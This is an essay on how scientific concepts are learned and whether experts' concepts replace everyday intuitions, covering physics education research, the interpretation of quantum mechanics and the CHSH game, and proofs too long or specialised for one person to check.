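Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course to sort textbook physics problems into groups. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, such as springs or slopes. The doctoral students sorted by the principle needed for the solution, so a problem about a spring could go with one about a slope if conservation of energy solved both. But the undergraduates had also studied conservation of energy, so they may have had the concept and failed to recognize where it applied.

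Michael McCloskey's research gives better evidence that students start with a different idea. He and his colleagues asked students where a ball will land if someone drops it while walking. About half thought it would fall straight down, although it keeps moving forward as it falls. McCloskey concluded that many people hold something like the medieval theory of impetus, in which a push gives an object an internal force that gradually runs out. People's memories may follow the same idea. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes an experiment in which people saw moving objects vanish and typically remembered them as further along a path that fits impetus better than Newton's laws. However, some of the errors McCloskey found may come from how he asked, as with the sketch of the ball in the spiral enclosure.

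Ordinary teaching changes these ideas less than teachers might hope. Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 6,542 students in 62 introductory physics courses, most of whom took a test called the Force Concept Inventory. Each question offers a Newtonian answer and several others that match common confusions, as *Brain activity links performance in science reasoning with conceptual approach* explains. Hake calculated how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

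*g* = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Traditional courses in Hake's survey had an average *g* of 0.23, or 23% of the possible improvement. Interactive courses, in which students worked on problems together and got immediate feedback, averaged 0.48. A class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% with traditional teaching and 69% with interactive teaching. Teachers volunteered many of these results, so unsuccessful interactive courses may be missing. But Scott Freeman and colleagues (2014) combined 225 studies from across the sciences, engineering and mathematics and also found that students learned more from active teaching. Even so, the interactive courses in Hake's survey achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

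### Three accounts of conceptual change

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, thinks that children have theories and that learning science can replace them, much as scientific revolutions replace theories in history. Sometimes one concept splits into two, as with heat and temperature, and sometimes two concepts merge. In Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*, Shtulman points out that young children think of the sun and the stars as completely different things, and think the same of moving objects and objects at rest. An astronomer classes the sun as a star, and a physicist treats rest and steady motion in a straight line as the same state.

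Chi argues that students struggle most when they have put a concept in the wrong basic category. Many think of heat as a substance that flows from one object into another, when it is a process involving the motion of huge numbers of molecules. Correcting individual beliefs about heat doesn't help much if the student still thinks heat is a substance. Chi therefore suggests teaching students about the right kind of process first. Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish objected in 2010 that physicists also talk about heat as if it were a substance when that is convenient. If experts can switch between the two categories, learning physics cannot simply mean abandoning one for the other.

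Andrea diSessa, a physicist who became an education researcher, doubts that beginners have a theory to replace. In his account, "knowledge in pieces", they have many small intuitions, such as "more effort gives more result", and different situations call up different ones. One of his examples is a vacuum cleaner whose pitch rises when someone covers the nozzle. The motor speeds up because it has less air to move and so less work to do, but people often say that it is working harder against the blockage. The intuition about effort is often right, and a physicist can keep it but needs to learn when to apply it.

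Carey's and diSessa's accounts differ on whether one person's mistakes fit together. Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou (2002) interviewed Greek children about forces and found that most of them used the word "force" consistently. DiSessa and colleagues (2004) asked American children similar questions and found much less consistency. The two teams questioned the children and scored their answers differently, so their results do not settle the matter. Children may well have something close to a theory about some topics and only scattered intuitions about others.

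### Fodor's objection

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept richer than the ones they already have:

1. To learn a concept, a person guesses what it applies to and checks the guess against examples.
2. To make the right guess, the person must already be able to think what the concept expresses.
3. Learning therefore cannot let anyone think something that they were unable to think before.

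Suppose an experimenter shows people cards and calls the ones that are red or square "flurgs". People can work out what the word means only if they can already think "red or square", so they learn a new word for a combination of old concepts. Most words have no such definition, so Fodor concluded that concepts such as "carburetor" must be innate. Many philosophers think this conclusion proves that one of his premises is false.

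Carey rejects the first premise. She argues that people can learn a set of symbols before they know what the symbols mean, and then use them to build new concepts, a process she calls bootstrapping. In her main example, counting, two-year-olds often recite "one, two, three, four, five" as they would a nursery rhyme. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. They can then work out what "seven" means, although none of their earlier concepts could represent exactly seven things. Similarly, a physics student can use "mass" and "force" in equations before understanding either, and learn what both mean from how the equations relate them.

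Defenders of Fodor reply that a child who notices the "one more" pattern must already be able to think "one more". Lance Rips and colleagues added in 2006 that the first few number words would also fit a system in which the numbers run in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so the child needs another reason to expect them to go on forever. Later experiments found that many children who can count out seven objects don't know that adding one to a set of five makes six. Carey's account of how children learn numbers is therefore probably not exactly right. But her general point, that a symbol can be useful to people before they fully understand it, still answers the claim that all concept learning must be guessing and checking.

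Even if Fodor were right, his argument would not explain why laypeople cannot follow experts, because both would have the same innate concepts.

### Old intuitions under time pressure

If learning science replaced people's old concepts, those concepts should no longer interfere with their answers. Shtulman and Valcarcel tested this by asking 65 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Science and intuition agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The table shows how often students were right and how much longer they took when the two conflicted.

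| Field | Correct, no conflict | Correct, conflict | Extra time with conflict (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 |
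| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |

Students were less accurate in all ten fields when science and intuition conflicted. In mechanics and evolution they did no better than guessing, so many of them may never have learned the science. Their mistakes in those two fields therefore can't show that an old idea survives beneath a new one. The delays in their answers are better evidence, because Shtulman and Valcarcel found statistically reliable delays in nine of the ten fields even when they counted only correct answers.

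Some of the statements are disputable. The researchers counted "Fire is composed of matter" as false, for example, although a flame contains hot gas. They concluded that ideas people give up late, such as those about motion, interfere more than ideas given up in early childhood. The accuracy figures support this, but the delays in the table are longer for the five fields that children usually learn early (the first five rows), averaging 0.38 seconds compared with 0.30 for the others.

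A larger 2012 version of the study tested 150 students, according to Scientific American. Later work extended the result to other groups. *Tensions between science and intuition across the lifespan* compared 104 people averaging about 20 years old with 48 averaging 65. The older people were just as accurate, but conflict between science and intuition slowed them down more, even though most had learned the science over forty years earlier.

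Professional scientists show the same pattern. Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked 80 scientists at universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT to judge explanations of natural events, and put some of the scientists under time pressure (*The Natural Design Default*, Bostonia, 2013). Some of the explanations wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as the claim that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2012) reports that hurried scientists accepted more of these explanations but still judged ordinary control statements accurately. The scientists accepted fewer than students did, but no fewer than humanities academics, according to The Psychologist. Long education of any kind seems to weaken the tendency, and scientific training seems to add little.

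But these scientists were often working outside their own subject. Shtulman and Young (2023), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that a string theorist may think about the origin of ozone no more often than anyone else. They therefore tried to reduce the conflict directly by giving 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either living things or matter, and tested them on both topics before and after. On the topic of the lesson, correct answers to counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%. The extra time these statements took fell from 0.14 to 0.10 seconds, but it fell just as much on the topic the lesson had not covered. The lesson seems to have helped students choose the scientific answer without stopping the intuitive one from coming to mind. Seven minutes is little practice, though, and more training might have made them faster. Schoenmakers and De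 Neys (2026), in *From Knowledge to Intuition*, are investigating whether scientific answers can become intuitive.

Shtulman and Valcarcel cite research in which adults with Alzheimer's disease accepted explanations such as "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink". Young children also accept these explanations, but healthy adults of the patients' age do not. If learning had erased the childhood idea, losing later abilities would probably not bring it back. This evidence does not depend on small differences in speed.

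### Advanced concepts in brain scans

Brain scans can show whether people use the same parts of the brain for scientific concepts as for everyday ones. In *Neural Representations of Physics Concepts*, Robert Mason and Marcel Just (2016) scanned nine physics and engineering students as they thought about 30 concepts such as momentum and wavelength. A computer program learned to rank the concepts by how well each matched a new scan. On average it ranked the correct concept about eighth out of 30, whereas guessing would put it between 15th and 16th. Mason and Just found four main patterns of activity, which they linked to rhythm, equations, the flow of energy and picturing motion. The areas linked to rhythm included some that are also active when people tap their fingers to music.

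Mason, Schumacher and Just (2021), in *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts*, scanned the brains of ten physics professors, using 45 concepts that ranged from velocity to dark matter. One pattern of brain activity separated classical concepts from those introduced since about 1900, which are often harder to picture. The newer concepts produced more activity in areas that other studies link to speculative reasoning and to judging whether the parts of a story fit together. But most brain areas take part in many tasks, so this does not prove that the professors were reasoning in those ways. Other physicists' ratings of how classical each concept was correlated only loosely with the scans (0.35).

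Brain scans of mathematicians show a clearer connection between expert and everyday thinking. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 mathematicians and 15 academics from the humanities while they judged statements about advanced mathematics and general knowledge. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they used brain areas that both groups used for simple arithmetic and recognizing numbers. These areas barely overlapped with those for language. Difficulty doesn't explain the result, because easy mathematics activated the mathematical areas more than hard questions about history and nature did. Amalric and Dehaene add that language might still matter while people are learning mathematics, and that mathematics probably has other foundations besides number.

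*Grounded understanding of abstract concepts* argues that science is far too recent for people to have evolved separate brain systems for it, so it is unsurprising that advanced concepts rely on older ones. Brain scans help to show which older systems people reuse, but not how the concepts relate to each other. Each point in Amalric and Dehaene's scans covers a cube 1.5 millimetres wide, with room for roughly a hundred thousand neurons, so 7 − 2 and a theorem in topology could activate the same points through quite different neurons. The scans also don't show that advanced mathematics develops from arithmetic. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says that becoming a mathematician might instead change how a person does arithmetic, and suggests scanning people while they learn.

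### Whether new concepts replace the old ones

Learning science replaces many of a person's beliefs. An astronomer does not believe that the sun goes round the Earth, even if she takes an extra quarter of a second to judge a statement about it. The evidence suggests that the concepts behind the old belief usually survive, and that people build new concepts over them.

What survives is less clear. Someone who hesitates over "Coats produce heat" may still have a childhood theory about warm things, or may only associate coats with warmth, as diSessa's account would predict. They may also be choosing between two meanings of a word. Shtulman and Young suggest that "Clouds have weight" brings to mind both the scientific sense of weight and an everyday sense that applies to things that feel heavy. The everyday sense is not a mistake, and physicists still need it for practical tasks such as lifting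 furniture.

This evidence comes almost entirely from topics children already have ideas about. Children have no intuitions about the Lagrangian, a function physicists use to derive how a system moves, so students learning it have no everyday version to suppress. Such advanced concepts build mostly on earlier science, and the studies did not test whether a physicist's first, cruder understanding of them also survives.

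Because experts keep their old concepts, they can understand laypeople more easily than laypeople can understand them. A physicist who hears "shut the door, you're letting the cold in" understands the request, even though cold is not a substance and heat is flowing out. A child who has only one concept of hotness has no second concept to switch to when the physicist explains why melting ice stays at 0 °C.

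## Quantum mechanics and concepts that cannot be pictured

A student who has learned to tell heat from temperature can still picture the molecules in a pan of water moving faster as it warms up. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms, electrons and light, has no such picture. Physicists use it to predict measurements very accurately, but a century after its discovery they disagree about what it describes.

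### How physicists lost their picture of the atom

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as a tiny solar system. Its electron could circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and gave off light when it jumped to a lower one. The model explained the colours of hydrogen's light but failed even for helium, which has just two electrons.

In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up on describing the electron's path. His theory, matrix mechanics, related only quantities that people could observe, such as the frequency and brightness of the light from an atom. It used tables of numbers that most physicists found unfamiliar. Even the hydrogen atom was extremely complicated to explain in this way, as De Haro and de Regt (2018) describe in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*

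Erwin Schrödinger published a rival theory in early 1926 that described the electron as a wave. Physicists already knew how to work with waves, and the theory gave the colours of light that hydrogen emits quite easily. Schrödinger also thought it was better because it was *anschaulich*, a German word for what people can visualize or grasp intuitively. He wrote that we cannot change our way of thinking in space and time, and "what we cannot comprehend within it we ...". Heisenberg dismissed Schrödinger's remarks about this as *Mist*, or crap, according to *How can it be like that?* (2023).

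However, Schrödinger's waves are easy to picture only for a single particle. A water wave has a height at each point on the surface, and the wave for one electron has a value at each point in space. The wave for two electrons has a value for each pair of points, one for the first electron and one for the second. Each point is specified by three numbers, so this wave exists in a mathematical space of six dimensions. For the six electrons of a carbon atom, the space has 18 dimensions.

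The extra dimensions contain information that two ordinary waves would leave out. Suppose we divide a box into 1,000 small cells. Describing an ordinary wave takes one number per cell, so describing two takes 2,000. Describing the wave for two electrons takes a million, one for each combination of the two electrons' positions, because it also specifies how those positions are related.

Schrödinger knew about this problem. *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, a history of the 1927 Solvay conference in Brussels, reports that he asked there what such a system really looks like in three dimensions. He suggested imagining it filling all of space, more densely in some places than in others. But he had admitted in a letter that the electrons in this picture would not stay together. Louis de Broglie objected at the same conference that an ordinary wave does not gain dimensions when someone adds a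 particle.

In 1927 Heisenberg gave *anschaulich* a broader meaning. He proposed that people grasp a theory intuitively if they can see its experimental consequences in simple cases and know that it does not contradict itself. *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) expresses doubt that this convinced his critics. Neither Heisenberg nor Schrödinger won the argument outright, since the theory that students learn today combines their approaches.

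### A game that entangled particles help to win

Two particles are entangled if their joint state cannot be split into a separate state for each. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that entanglement has consequences that conflict with everyday assumptions. The simplest way to explain them is a game named CHSH after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who extended Bell's work in 1969. Two players, Alice and Bob, cooperate against a referee:

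1. Alice and Bob agree on a plan, then go to separate rooms and can no longer communicate.
2. The referee tosses a coin for each player and sends them a question, which is either 0 or 1.
3. Each player answers 0 or 1 without knowing the other's question.
4. If both questions are 1, the players win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob decide all their answers in advance. Each needs an answer to two possible questions, which makes 16 possible plans. If both always answer 0, they lose only when both questions are 1, so they win 75% of the time.

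No plan wins for all four pairs of questions. To win whenever at least one question is 0, the players need Alice's answer to 0 to match both of Bob's answers, and her answer to 1 to match Bob's answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose when both questions are 1. *Quantum Information Processing* (2020) points out that tossing coins to choose a plan does not help, because the players still use one of the 16 plans.

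The players can win more often if they share entangled photons, which are particles of light. Light has a direction of polarization, and a filter lets a photon through with a probability that depends on the angle between this direction and the filter. Each player takes one photon from an entangled pair, turns a filter to an angle that depends on the question, and answers 0 if the photon gets through and 1 if it does not. For the right kind of pair, the two answers agree with probability

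cos²(*θ*),

where *θ* is the angle between the two filters. If the filters are parallel, the answers always agree, and if they are at right angles, the answers always differ. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) give the best angles in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*:

| Alice's question | Bob's question | Alice's filter | Bob's filter | Angle between them | Winning answers | Chance of winning |
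|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | Same | 85.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | Same | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | Same | 85.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | Different | 85.4% |

In the first three rows, the answers agree with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 85.4%. In the last row, where the players want the answers to differ, the answers agree only 14.6% of the time. Quantum mechanics allows no better strategy.

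Perfect agreement between parallel filters isn't surprising by itself. If someone puts one glove of a pair in each of two boxes, whoever opens one box knows which glove is in the other. Bell invented a simple model in which particles similarly carry instructions from their source. In a photon version, the answers always agree when the filters are parallel, but agreement falls in a straight line as the angle between them grows. It is 75% at 22.5° and 25% at 67.5°, so the players win exactly 75% of the time. The quantum curve falls more slowly at first, and no set of instructions can reproduce it.

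Alice cannot use the photons to send Bob a message. Whatever she does, his results look like tosses of a fair coin, and the pattern appears only when someone compares his results with hers.

### A test with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart

Early experiments confirmed the quantum prediction but had at least one of two loopholes. In some, a signal could have passed between the two sides in time to affect the results. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and the ones they caught might not have been typical.

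*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that closed both loopholes. It used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between them, and the equipment on each side selected a measurement and recorded the result in less time. About six in a billion attempts to entangle the electrons succeeded, and a third station between the diamonds signalled each success. The researchers counted every trial that followed a signal, so they did not have to assume that a selected group of trials was typical.

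They reported their results as a score *S*, which is related to the probability *p* of winning the game by

*S* = 8*p* − 4.

The limit of 75% corresponds to *S* = 2, and the best quantum strategy gives about 2.83. An experiment of 245 trials over 220 hours gave 2.42 ± 0.20, equivalent to winning about 80% of the time. If the limit of 2 applied, the chance of a result at least this high would be no more than 3.9%.

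That would be fairly weak evidence on its own. But *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports that two other groups found violations of Bell's inequality with photons less than three months later. Later experiments with atoms and superconductors agreed, and the result is now about as secure as any in physics.

### Which everyday assumption has to go

The limit of 75% follows from several assumptions that most people would accept without thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem* (2004) discusses them in detail. In simplified form, they are:

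- Nothing done in one place can affect a distant place faster than light.
- If two distant events are correlated and neither affects the other, something in their common past explains the correlation.
- Each measurement has exactly one result.
- The choice of what to measure is independent of the state of the particles.
- Causes come before their effects.

These assumptions cannot all be true, but the experiments do not show which is false. Giving up only the idea that particles carry predetermined outcomes would not explain the results. Suppose each photon instead has only a probability of passing through its filter, which depends on the filter's angle and on whatever the two photons shared at their source. Players using such photons would still win at most 75% of the time.

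Physicists have proposed many interpretations of quantum mechanics, meaning accounts of how its mathematics relates to the world. Their supporters usually give up different assumptions:

| Interpretation | Main idea | What its supporters give up |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen and epistemic views | The quantum state is a tool for predicting results, or describes someone's information | An explanation in the common past, or the demand for any account of what produces the results |
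| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the world | One result per measurement |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | The ban on influences faster than light |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wave sometimes collapses by itself, at random | An explanation in the common past |
| Retrocausality | The choice of measurement affects the particles at their source | Causes before effects |
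| Superdeterminism | Something in the past determines both the choice and the result | An independent choice of measurement |

Superdeterminism has a particularly serious drawback. Shimony, Horne and Clauser argued in 1976 that anyone who worries about such hidden links could dismiss almost any experiment. In a drug trial, for instance, a sceptic could say that the coin tosses used to assign treatment were somehow linked to which patients would recover anyway. Experimenters have also made such a link hard to believe by using unusual sources to choose their measurements. One team combined random numbers with the digits of π and data from films such as *Back to the Future*.

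A physicist can fully understand Bell's proof and the data and still have to choose between interpretations. Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026) wrote *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* together because they agree on the mathematics and the experiments but not on what follows, and none of them persuaded the others. All three deny that measurements nobody made would have had definite results. But Gill accepts randomness as a basic feature of the world that is not confined to one place, Helland thinks quantum mechanics describes what observers can know, and Jongejan is developing a theory with hidden variables.

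### What physicists say the theory means

In 2025 *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and received over 1,100 replies. *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of the journal's report, says that 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% epistemic views, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohmian mechanics and about 4% spontaneous collapse. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct. The rest considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances.

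The researchers also disagreed about the quantum state. 36% said that the wavefunction, the mathematical expression for that state, represents something real, 47% that it is only a useful tool, and 8% that it describes beliefs about experimental results. Even people who chose the same interpretation did not always mean the same thing by it. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29% considered the wavefunction real and 63% thought it was only information about probabilities.

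Electrons that pass through a barrier with two slits form a pattern typical of waves. Another question was whether an electron that nobody observes goes through both slits. Although all the respondents would calculate the same pattern, 31% said yes, 14% said no, and 48% said the question was meaningless.

Most of the researchers *Nature* contacted did not reply, and those who did may care more about interpretation than the rest, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the disagreement is clearly real. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) reports similar disagreement in a smaller 2011 survey of 33 participants at a conference on the foundations of physics.

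This makes quantum mechanics different from the chess master's chunks or the concept of heat. Physicists agree on how to calculate the result of an experiment, but not on what happens to the photons between the source and the filters. Better teaching can help an outsider learn the calculation, which may take years, but it cannot provide an agreed picture of what the photons do.

### Whether physicists understand quantum mechanics

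Schrödinger would probably have said that physicists who cannot picture what happens do not understand it. Bohr thought this demand was impossible to meet, because quantum experiments rule out a simple description "by means of visualizable pictures" (quoted in *In our mind's eye*, 2023). But he also insisted that people must describe the experiments in the terms of classical physics, the physics that came before quantum mechanics, so that they can tell each other what they did and found. The CHSH game fits this view well. Its questions, filters and answers are ordinary things, and a layperson can follow the proof of the 75% limit. Ordinary concepts fail only when someone tries to explain how the players exceed that limit.

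Other physicists expected intuition to adapt. Wolfgang Pauli believed that matrix mechanics would become intelligible once physicists got used to it, according to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024). Sean Carroll, who supports the many-worlds interpretation, says that it requires a dramatic change in our intuitions, and that we should expect this from a fundamental theory.

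That change can be slow for students. Singh and Marshman (2015) conclude in *A Review of Student Difficulties in Upper-Level Quantum Mechanics* that many students in advanced courses lack a working understanding of the basic concepts, whatever their university, textbook or teacher. These students often confuse closely related concepts, much as beginners do in introductory physics.

A superposition, a quantum combination of several possibilities, is different from not knowing which possibility is true, though the two are easy to confuse. A photon polarized at 45° is in a superposition of vertical and horizontal polarization. It passes through a vertical filter half the time, and so does a photon picked at random from a batch in which half are vertical and half horizontal. But the first photon always passes through a filter at 45°, while the second still passes only half the time. A student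 who thinks the first photon is actually either vertical or horizontal will wrongly predict that it passes through the 45° filter only half the time.

Physicists learn to avoid such mistakes, so training does change what they expect, but it does not lead them to agree on what the theory means. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down *Nature*'s survey by career stage and finds a range of views in every generation. This suggests that familiarity alone does not settle the matter, since even physicists who grew up with the century-old theory disagree about its meaning.

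The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill that does not depend on visualization. In his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities they value for making it easier to use. One test is whether they can recognize its typical consequences without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist can tell that an electron has more energy in a smaller box, because only shorter waves fit and a shorter wave means more momentum. This test is close to what Heisenberg meant by *anschaulich* in 1927. On this account, both sides in the 1920s had a point, because wave mechanics was more intelligible to physicists trained on waves, but physicists with other skills could come to understand a theory they could not picture.

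De Regt's test is a good way to tell whether someone has the concept of a quantum state, in the sense of being able to predict and reason with it, and many physicists pass. Schrödinger could still object that they have only learned to use the theory and do not know what it is about. The survey gives this objection some support, since people who can use the theory disagree about what exists. But the objection applies to everyone, including experts, so it does not show that experts have a concept that other people could never learn.

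### Pictures made for the new concepts

Physicists still use pictures. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced diagrams for the quantum theory of light and electrons. In a simple one, two lines for electrons come together and move apart, with a wavy line for a photon between them. De Haro and de Regt stress that such a diagram is a tool for calculation and does not represent a physical process, even though it looks like a map of what the particles did. Each diagram stands for one term in a long sum, and physicists must combine the terms to predict what they will observe. The diagrams confused people at first, and physicists learned to use them through practice and from colleagues who already could, much as chick sexers learn their trade.

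The Bloch sphere is a picture of a quantum state itself. It works for any system with two basic possibilities, such as a photon that can be vertical or horizontal. Vertical is the top of the sphere and horizontal is the bottom. Every other point on the surface is a superposition of the two, and those on the equator are equal mixtures in the sense that a vertical filter lets half of such photons through. If *θ* is now the angle between a point and the top of the sphere, as seen from the centre, the probability of passing a vertical filter is

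cos²(*θ*/2).

A physicist can therefore estimate the result of a measurement by looking at the sphere, without calculating it, as de Regt's test requires. But directions on the sphere differ from directions in the laboratory. Vertical and horizontal polarization, which are at right angles in the laboratory, are at opposite points on the sphere.

The picture also fails for entangled particles. Two points on two spheres take four numbers to specify, while the joint state of two photons takes six. For ten photons, the figures are 20 and 2,046. In the pair that Alice and Bob use, each photon by itself behaves completely at random, so it must be drawn as a dot at the centre of its sphere. Two unrelated photons with random polarization would be drawn the same way, yet the players would win only half their games with them, compared with 85.4% with the entangled pair.

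## Proofs that specialists cannot check or share

Physicists can agree on every prediction of quantum mechanics and still disagree about what the theory describes. Mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether someone has proved a theorem, because anyone who doubts a proof can look for the step that fails, provided they can read it. But some proofs are too long for one person to check, some depend on computer calculations that nobody could repeat by hand, and some use concepts that other specialists have not learned.

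A proof is surveyable if a competent person can read through it and grasp it as a whole. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good example. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. A reader who follows this has checked every step and can also see why the theorem is true.

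### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that a map with any of these arrangements needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that does. The calculations took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and no human could read through them.

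The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read and check every step, but no one could do that with this proof. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly through an experiment with a machine, much as physicists learn from experiments. He imagined Martian mathematicians who at first check the proofs of a genius named Simon, but later accept some results only because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

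Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability helps people check a proof but is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer is another aid to checking, like pencil and paper. That is a good answer if the question is whether the theorem is true. But a reader of Euclid's proof learns why there are infinitely many primes, while someone who trusts the computer learns much less about why four colours are enough.

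### A proof of ten thousand pages

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups, so they are somewhat like prime numbers. The 24 rotations of a cube break down this way, but the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form a simple group. According to the classification of finite simple groups, every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

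About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s. It fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. A specialist can survey any one article, but nobody can hold the whole proof in mind.

Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one part, on a class called quasithin groups, depended on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages. They found no new simple groups, so the list had been right. Aschbacher later admitted that in the 1990s he had often called the classification a theorem although he knew that, formally, it was not one. In 2008 two other mathematicians filled a smaller gap caused by a miscalculation.

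Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile started a second-generation proof, which puts the argument in one place and should take about 5,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. The tenth appeared in 2023, with more to come. Stephen Ornes reported in Scientific American in 2015 that the few people who understood the whole strategy were growing old and feared the knowledge would die with them. The articles would survive, but a reader who doubted a step might have nobody to ask what it was for. The obstacle here is mainly the division of labour, as no single idea in the proof is known to be too hard for a specialist to understand.

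### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it (π/√18). Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. Balls can be arranged in infinitely many ways, so Hales first reduced the problem to a few thousand patterns of balls around a central one, then used a computer to show that none of them could give a denser packing than the grocer's. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

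The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy. They would have had to check that every program matched its description in the text. Running the programs again would not have been enough, because a mistake in the code would produce the same wrong answer each time.

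Hales responded by writing a formal proof with about twenty collaborators, and they finished it in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof traces every step back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that a computer usually checks it. The four-colour theorem also has a formal proof. Formal proof has therefore largely solved the checking problem that the referees could not, but it has not made either argument shorter or easier to understand.

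### What Thurston wanted from a proof

For Hales, what matters in mathematics is consistency and reliability. But the geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one means of doing so. He thought people were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and that doubts about the theorem had little to do with it.

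Thurston also described how a correct proof can fail to spread. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual style for readers who shared his background. Within a few years most people had left the subject, partly because they thought he was about to finish it and partly because newcomers found his papers hard to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and the field grew.

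He noticed that one specialist can often explain an idea to another in minutes, with sketches and gestures, although the same idea takes an hour to explain in a lecture and days to understand from a paper. Much of what the listener learns in conversation is never written down. An author who writes hundreds of pages in a new language and gives few lectures is therefore hard to follow, even if every line is correct.

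### What the abc conjecture says

The abc conjecture, which dates from 1985, concerns three positive whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The radical of a number is the product of its different prime factors, each counted once. For 1 + 8 = 9, the product of the three numbers is 72, or 2³ × 3², so its radical is 2 × 3 = 6. The quality of the triple compares *c* with this radical:

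*q* = log *c* / log rad(*abc*)

Here the quality is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23. A quality above 1 means *c* is larger than the radical, which happens only if the three numbers have many repeated prime factors. Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* gives 1,024 + 81 = 1,105 as an example of the more usual pattern. The first two numbers are powers of 2 and 3, but their sum is 5 × 13 × 17, with no repeated factors.

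| Triple | Different primes | Radical | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 + 1,024 = 1,105 | 2, 3, 5, 13, 17 | 6,630 | 0.80 |
| 1 + 8 = 9 | 2, 3 | 6 | 1.23 |
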